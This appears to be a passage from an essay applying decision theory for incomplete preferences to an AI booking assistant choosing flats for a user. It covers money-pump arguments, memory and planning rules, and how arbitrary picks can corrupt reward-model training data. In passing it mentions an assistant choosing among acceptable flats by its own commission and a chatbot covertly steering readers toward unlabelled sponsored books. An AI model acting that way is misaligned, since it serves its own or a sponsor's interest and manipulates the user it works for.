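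This makes the case for Quinn stronger than the case for booking an unseen flat in place of M. It depends only on her preferring A+ to A and B+ to B, so it also applies to the user who values balance. The comparison with M depends on how she feels about averages.

### The case for leaving her free to choose Price

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield accept choosing Quinn but reject a requirement to do so. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any action whose result is no worse than the alternatives however the world turns out. Choosing Price meets this condition whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is also permitted.

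They also deny that the two choices are alike. When Quinn is the only agent, the user prefers the improved flat whether the coin lands heads or tails, but with two agents she prefers it in neither case. If the coin is biased, she should still take the improvements when there is one agent, but when there are two, prospectism may no longer require her to choose Quinn. Given the flats' scores, Quinn is ahead on both counts only if Price's chance of getting A is between 45% and 55%. Bales and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that our intuition about the one-agent choice isn't based on prospects at all. A prospectist can answer that a biased coin changes the prospects each agent offers. If Price has a five-in-six chance of getting A, Price's expected working-life score is 7.3 and Quinn's is 5.1, so the user has a reason to choose Price.

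Hare also argued that the dollar is a reason to take one box and that nothing favours the other. Bales and colleagues reply that counting reasons one at a time can mislead. Suppose a charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for suits and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box. On heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. The left-hand box is clearly the better choice, because only it can contain both a suit and the casual voucher, and the suit is worth far more alongside that voucher. Counting reasons one at a time misses this. Both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so the dollar seems to favour the right-hand box. The example weakens Hare's argument but not the one from stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes.

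Another argument is that a user may lack a preference now if she knows she would lack one with more information. Hare calls this view *deferentialism*, and the review of *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates it with a rescue example. If you wouldn't prefer saving one particular person in two and a half hours to saving another in three, you may also have no preference when you don't know who is where. Likewise, the flat-hunter knows that she would have no preference if she saw the coin, so she may have none now.

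Francis and Gustafsson answer with a case that involves only A and A+. Suppose Price has A+ on heads and A on tails, and Quinn has the reverse. She knows she won't be indifferent once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. So she can't always adopt the attitude she would have with full information, and deferentialists need to explain why she may do so when that attitude is a lack of preference.

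As Francis and Gustafsson present it, Miriam Schoenfield's 2014 argument is that rules for gambles exist to help us get outcomes we prefer. The user is certain she won't prefer Quinn's flat to Price's, so a rule that requires choosing Quinn doesn't help her. Francis and Gustafsson reply that she cares about flats because of what they offer her. On working life, Price is ahead by 3.6 points on heads and Quinn by 4.4 on tails. On home life, Quinn is ahead by 4.4 on heads and Price by 3.6 on tails. Each consideration favours Quinn overall, even though neither settles which flat is better once the coin has landed.

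That reply seems right for someone whose indecision comes from two clear considerations, as the flat-hunter's does. It is less convincing for someone who can't say what draws her to each option. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for such people can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. An assistant can book through Quinn whichever side is right, because Competitiveness allows Quinn as well.

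### An argument against incompleteness itself

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related case to argue that no two options are incomparable in value. Their version involves two people. Suppose that two users have the flat-hunter's preferences, that there are enough copies of each flat, and that a housing association is considering two schemes:

| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
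|---|---|---|
| Split | one user gets A, the other B | they swap |
| Match | both get A+ | both get B |

Under Split, each user has even chances of A and B. Under Match, each has even chances of A+ and B, which is better than the chances under Split. Match is therefore better overall by a principle called Personal Good, on which one scheme is better than another if it gives everyone chances at least as good and someone better chances.

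But Split always gives one user A and the other B, while Match gives two copies of A+ or two copies of B. If A and B are incomparable, neither of Match's results is better than either of Split's. Adding up the users' scores confirms this, since Split always gives (12, 10), while Match gives (16.8, 6.8) or (8, 14). Under the principle of Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's, so Match isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that we should stop assuming A and B are incomparable.

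Negative Dominance is weaker than the principles that permit choosing Price. It doesn't even rule out preferring Quinn, because Quinn might supply A+ while Price might supply A, and A+ is better than A. Someone who favors Quinn still has to address this argument.

Tarsney and colleagues say that defenders of incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if, like Broome, they see incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. They add that this rules out deferentialism. Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to Negative Dominance. Someone can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday, or toss a coin to get either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, she should prefer the fixed package. Yet she may be unable to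 rank that package against either result of the toss.

The flat-hunter also violates Negative Dominance, because she prefers a coin toss between A and B to M but prefers neither A nor B to M. Anyone who accepts the expected multi-utility theorem has to allow preferences like hers. The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and change the theory of gambles. Lederman shows that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, and develops a consistent theory that gives up independence.

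The job example seems more convincing than Negative Dominance, so the argument doesn't show that every pair of options must be comparable. Even if it did, it would show only how options compare in value. Users would still have gaps in their preferences, and assistants would still have to make choices for them, such as which flat to book.

### Judging the booking afterwards

Suppose the assistant books A, and its developer later wants to know whether that was a good decision for the user. Economists usually judge such a decision by whether it gave her what she prefers, but she has no preference between A and B.

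In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed using only a person's choices to judge whether a change makes her better off. They record what she chose and the *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of the list or a deadline, that affect choices but shouldn't affect what is good for her. Their *unambiguous choice relation* ranks x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any of the recorded conditions. Moving her from y to x then counts as an improvement.

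If she chooses something from every menu, this relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above M, and M above A. Then she couldn't choose any of them from a menu of all three, because each flat would have another above it.

Suppose a user always chooses A over C, whatever order the assistant lists them in, but chooses whichever of A and B is listed first. Her preference relation ranks A above C and leaves A and B unranked. If we judge the assistant by this relation, booking C when A is available is a mistake, but booking either A or B is not. This is a useful minimum standard, but it still allows the assistant to act in its own interest. If A+, A, A−, B, M and C are all available, then A+, B and M all meet the standard, and the assistant could choose among those three by commission.

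More data can make the standard even less demanding. Each ranking has to hold in every recorded situation, so new observations of the same flats can remove rankings but never add any. If the user takes A over A− forty-nine times and taps A− once by mistake, the relation no longer ranks the two flats. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices when other evidence shows that the user misunderstood the options. This helps with slips, but not with a user who understands both flats and picks differently on different days.

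Forced choices can also suggest rankings the user doesn't have. If she always picks A for its shorter commute when she has to choose, the relation puts A above B. The developer would then count booking B as a mistake, even though she can't rank the two.

Asking her whether she is happy with the booking doesn't settle it either. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes an exchange between Robert Sugden, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends nudging. Sunstein suggests judging a nudge by what people think afterwards. Sugden points to Sunstein's own example of a man who faces an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way someone nudges him. The flat-hunter might likewise enjoy her short commute from A, or her evenings with friends if the assistant had booked B, so her satisfaction wouldn't show that the assistant chose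 the right flat.

The developer can learn more by checking how the assistant reached its decision. Did it leave out any flat she preferred to A? Did it look up the train times before treating her as undecided? Did she agree to the policy it used, and did it tell her about any commission? An assistant can fail these checks even if she loves the flat. It should also favour a booking she can cancel, because she may form a preference after a week of the new commute.

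## Keeping a series of decisions consistent

An assistant can pick an undominated flat every time and still leave the user worse off. Suppose the flat-hunter has reserved A. On Monday the assistant moves her reservation to B, which she can't rank against A. On Thursday it moves the reservation to A−, which she can't rank against B. She had no preference against either swap, but together they leave her with a flat that she likes less than A and that scores 0.4 points lower on both counts.

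An assistant built on a language model can easily do this if every conversation starts afresh, because on Thursday it may have no record that she ever had A.

### The money-pump argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate whose preferences among three contracts run in a circle. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each swap, and after three swaps is back with the first contract and $60 poorer. The flat-hunter's preferences contain no such circle. Gustafsson argues that the gaps in them make her exploitable anyway, and concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. The argument rests on ten premises:

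| Premise | What it means for the flats |
|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | Her gap between A and B survives some worsening of at least one of them |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If the gap survives a worsening of A, it also survives some worsening of B |
| Irrationality of single sourings | Giving up A for a choice between A− and B, and then picking A−, is irrational as a sequence |
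| Rational decomposition | If a sequence is irrational but her beliefs and preferences aren't, at least one choice in it is irrational |
| Decision-tree separability | Only the flats she can still get affect whether a choice is rational |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what she actually picks later |
| Backward induction | She predicts her later choices and allows for them, at least where she can get there without an irrational choice |
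| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what she could have kept for free |
| Possibility | Someone could really make her the offers below |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that force her into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them |

If she knew on Monday that A− was coming, these apply to her two swaps. The swaps are irrational as a sequence, so at least one of them is irrational. Thursday's can't be, because A has gone by then and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so Monday's must be. Whether Monday's swap was rational can't depend on what she does on Thursday, so moving to B was irrational even if she would have stayed there. This gives Gustafsson a rule of precaution that one shouldn't give up a flat for a later choice that might bring something worse and can't bring anything better.

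Now suppose a letting agent makes her up to four offers while she holds A, and she knows them all in advance. A−− scores 7.2 and 2.2, and B− scores 3.6 and 6.6.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | A− | Second offer |
| Second | A−− | Third offer |
| Third | B | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | B− | She keeps A |

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she can't rank B− and A and so might pick either. Declining the third offer could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. Under Precaution, she would therefore accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and again she might pick either. Declining the first offer could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts A−, although she could have kept A by declining all four offers.

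The precaution rule is the hardest part to believe because it forbids Monday's move to B even if she is certain that she would refuse A− on Thursday. Gustafsson admits that this looks puzzling, but replies that the rule can be derived without any assumption about what she believes she will choose later. If she can be certain because refusing A− would be the only rational choice, then the objection to the rule is an objection to separability.

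Gustafsson defends separability by treating a lost flat as a sunk cost. One could reply that rationality requires the chooser to keep to a plan unless she prefers to leave it. Gustafsson agrees that this requirement would block the argument. But if the chooser planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer, why would taking B− be irrational? She left B− out of her plan because B was better, and B is no longer available.

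That is a fair point about what reason demands of a person at the fourth offer, but a developer has to decide which policy would serve the user. Refusing A− on Thursday isn't irrational either, since she can't rank it against B, so the developer can build an assistant that always refuses it. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, makes a related distinction. Philosophers usually argue that rational agents must satisfy an axiom such as completeness, while people in AI safety often infer that advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. Thornley replies that money-pump conclusions aren't theorems, and that the argument against incomplete preferences relies on the probably false assumption that the agent won't adopt a policy that protects it from being money-pumped.

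### Remembering, planning or staying put

Under the policy Thornley has in mind, an agent never chooses an option worse than one already turned down. So on Thursday the assistant checks its list, finds that the user gave up A on Monday, and refuses A−. The policy resembles the "caprice" rule from Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. That paper is about people with unsettled beliefs, and it argues that the earlier rules for them were all incoherent.

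The list can be short. If she has turned down both A and A−, the assistant needs to keep only A, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. The rule needs an exception for bad luck. If B falls through and A− is the only flat left, an assistant that refused A− because she had turned down A would leave her with nowhere to live.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, has the assistant choose among whole plans instead. The assistant lists each plan's possible outcomes, removes any plan that is worse than another, and follows one of the rest. If it later reconsiders, it also removes plans that are worse than something available earlier. Petersen proves that, under certainty, such an agent never ends up with an outcome it prefers less than one it could have had, and extends the result to many cases that involve chance. The rule about earlier options never forces the agent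 to choose against a preference, because it only applies when the agent's preferences don't settle the choice.

The economist Michael Mandler defends the simpler policy of keeping the status quo. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) explains this behaviour by fixed but incomplete preferences. Many behavioural economists instead let preferences change with what a person owns, which makes it impossible to judge whether the person's decisions leave them better or worse off. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler adds that incomplete preferences don't make someone irrational.

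The status quo rule requires no memory of rejected flats. If she passed over a flat because she didn't prefer it to the one she had, and has since swapped only for flats she liked more, then by transitivity she can't prefer the rejected flat to her current one. As with a single booking, though, the result depends on where she starts. Mu (2019) studies this way of working through a list in *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*. She ends with A+ if the list runs A, B, A+, but stays with B if it runs B, A, A+.

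A further case separates the rules. She has A, the assistant can swap it for B, and only someone who holds B can get A+. Here is where she might end up:

| Rule | B on offer, then A− | The agent's four offers | B on offer, then A+ | What the assistant must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each swap alone | A, B or A− | A, B or B− | A, B or A+ | Only her current flat |
| Never go below a rejected option | A or B | A or B | A, B or A+ | The best flats she has turned down |
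| Choose among whole plans | A or B | A or B | B or A+ | What was available at the start |
| Keep the status quo | A | A | A | Only her current flat |

All the rules except the first protect her from both sequences of bad offers. Only the planning rule ensures that she doesn't stay in A when she could have had A+, and only if the assistant knows that A+ is coming. Most users searching for housing usually don't know what will be offered next, so keeping a list of rejected flats is the sensible minimum, and the assistant can also plan when it can see several steps ahead.

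### What consistency costs

These protections make later choices depend on earlier ones. Suppose two users with identical preferences both hold B and are offered A−. The first user gave up A last week, so her assistant must refuse A−, but the second user's assistant may accept it because she was never offered A. Anyone watching the first assistant would wrongly conclude that its user prefers B to A−.

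Petersen calls this narrowing of the acceptable options *trammelling*, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. A− was never acceptable while A was available, so refusing it later doesn't narrow the acceptable options. Trammelling can happen when new options appear that the agent hadn't imagined, as A− may have on Thursday. Petersen also shows that trammelling is limited if the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The choice among the groups' best options then always stays open, however many decisions the agent has faced.

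A+, A, A−, B and M form three groups, with the three versions of A in one and B and M each in their own, so A+, B and M remain options. Adding C violates the proof's assumptions, because she can compare C with both A and B but can't compare A with B. This causes no problem here because C is the worst flat on the list, but real listings often won't divide so neatly into groups.

Old refusals can also go out of date. If she turned down A when she worked in the city centre and has since changed jobs, A's working-life score is no longer 8. The assistant should compare A− with what A would be worth to her today.

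### Would she gain from a complete ranking?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Suppose the flat-hunter holds M, and next week either A or B will become free, with equal chances. An assistant that keeps the status quo would refuse both. It does better on average if it commits now to a different policy:

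| Policy | Average scores | Best for a user whose weight on working life is |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | (5.5, 4.5) | no weight at all |
| Take A, refuse B | (6.75, 3.75) | above 0.625 |
| Take B, refuse A | (4.75, 5.75) | below 0.375 |
| Take whichever comes | (6, 5) | between 0.375 and 0.625 |

Accepting whichever offer comes is better than refusing both, just as a coin toss between A and B is better than M. Wentworth and Lorell compare her two utility functions to committee members with vetoes, who each give up one veto in exchange for the other's. Each policy that isn't ruled out is also one that a user with a complete ranking would choose.

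The table also supports their critics, because three policies remain and she can't rank them. An assistant that compares whole plans will avoid refusing both, but it doesn't have to adopt one particular weight. In the discussion under Petersen's article, a critic objects that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen answers that one pick doesn't predict the next, since an agent that takes B from A, A+ and B today may take A+ from the same three tomorrow.

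Wentworth has also suggested that the counterexamples depend on small decision problems in which many possible trades never come up. Petersen replies that the proofs don't assume any particular size. Both points can be right, because an assistant that treats its decisions separately has more chances to go wrong in a larger problem. Suppose she needs one flat for spring and another for autumn, and each time she could have one at (6, 6). The assistant books (7, 4) for spring and (4, 7) for autumn. The memory rule allows both, because she can't rank either flat against (6, 6) and neither is worse than anything she turned down. But her average over the year is (5.5, 5.5), which is worse on both measures than taking (6, 6) twice.

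So Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest for small, repeated decisions whose effects add up. If she traded work against home at a consistent rate in those decisions, she would avoid real losses, and the assistant could ask her to agree to such a rate. The argument is weaker for a single decision, such as signing a lease, because averages matter less.

### When an arbitrary pick becomes data

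If an assistant learns from its own bookings, a rule for staying consistent can lead it to mistake an arbitrary choice for the user's preference. Suppose the flat-hunter takes three short lets. The assistant assumes she has a fixed weight on working life, initially treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and logs each booking as her preference. In autumn she can't rank A and B, so the assistant tosses a coin.

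| Let | Flats available | If the coin picks A | If the coin picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | A and B | Books A, infers a weight above 0.5 | Books B, infers a weight below 0.5 |
| Winter | M and B | Books M, infers a weight above 0.625 | Books B, learns nothing new |
| Spring | A and M | Books A, learns nothing new | Books M, infers a weight below 0.375 |

In the first outcome, the average of the remaining weights after autumn is 0.75, which gives M a score of 5.25 and B 4.75, so the assistant books M for winter without asking. That booking raises the assistant's estimate further, and A wins easily in spring. In the log, A now ranks above M and M above B. If the coin had landed the other way, B would rank above M and M above A.

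Neither log contains a contradiction, so both would pass a consistency test. The assistant has also stopped asking her about these flats, because it treats her answer as known. If the developer trains a reward model on many such logs, the model will learn the assistant's habits along with the users' preferences, and any bias in how the assistant settles unranked pairs will affect people who never faced those choices.

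The remedy is to record why each flat won, along with what else was available and what she said:

| Booking | Reason on file | What the assistant may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Coin toss, after she said she couldn't rank them | She can't rank A and B |
| M over B | The assistant's own estimate | Nothing |
| B over A− | She had already given up A | Nothing about B and A− |
| A over C | She compared them and chose A | She prefers A to C |

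If these reasons had been recorded, the assistant would have had no estimate to act on when winter came, and it would have asked her. The developer shouldn't just delete the arbitrary bookings, because a model trained only on the pairs she could rank would never learn which ones she couldn't rank. Each record also has to keep its reason when it moves into a training set, because "A chosen, B rejected" alone doesn't show whether the choice was arbitrary.

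### When the user settles the matter herself

Gaps in a user's preferences don't have to last. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that someone whose options are on a par can commit to one of them, and so create a new reason for choosing it. She can also drift into an option, which means taking it without committing to it. The flat-hunter changes what the assistant should do for her if she decides to be a person who lives near her friends, but not if she takes B just because it was on the screen.

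The assistant needs to know which decisions a commitment covers. "I'm going for B" settles one booking. If she says "My home life matters at least as much as my work" and is now willing to weigh the two scores against each other, her weight on working life is at most 0.5. She then prefers B to both A and M. But she still can't rank A and M, or even A+ and B, because A+ scores higher than B at weights between 0.45 and 0.5. Her earlier "I can't rank these" wasn't a mistake, and the assistant should keep it in the record with its date.

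Experience can also fill a gap in her preferences, but the assistant can easily mistake staying put for a new preference. Suppose she has lived in A for six months and turns down a move to B. Mandler's account explains this without any change in her preferences. The assistant learns more when her lease ends and she has to move anyway, if B and an apartment identical to A are both available and equally easy to move to. She has formed a new preference if she now prefers the apartment identical to A, but if she still can't rank the two, she turned down B only to keep what she had.

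Even if the user really does prefer A, the assistant may have created that preference by choosing A for her, perhaps describing it warmly, and then asking how she liked it. Her own account won't always reveal this influence. For example, most readers didn't notice when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot tried to steer them towards sponsored books that weren't labelled as sponsored.

If the assistant records its coin tosses, a developer can check whether users' later preferences come from learning about the options or from being assigned one. Suppose 200 users can't rank flats A and B, and have agreed to let a coin decide. Half move into A and half into B, and six months later the assistant asks all of them which they prefer. If 70% of both groups prefer B, living in the flats has probably taught people something about them. If 80% of each group prefer the flat they were given, the booking has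 shaped their preferences, through habit or attachment. The developer can test whether the assistant's words add to this effect by giving some users, chosen at random, only a plain list of facts.

A single user provides less evidence, and the most useful is when she first expressed the preference. The assistant is less likely to have caused a preference she volunteered before it recommended anything than one that appeared the day after a recommendation. The preference is also more likely to be her own if she gives a reason the assistant never mentioned, or keeps it when another assistant describes the flats in the opposite order. If the preference's origin is unclear, the assistant can follow it for the next booking while still showing her flats like the one she didn't get.
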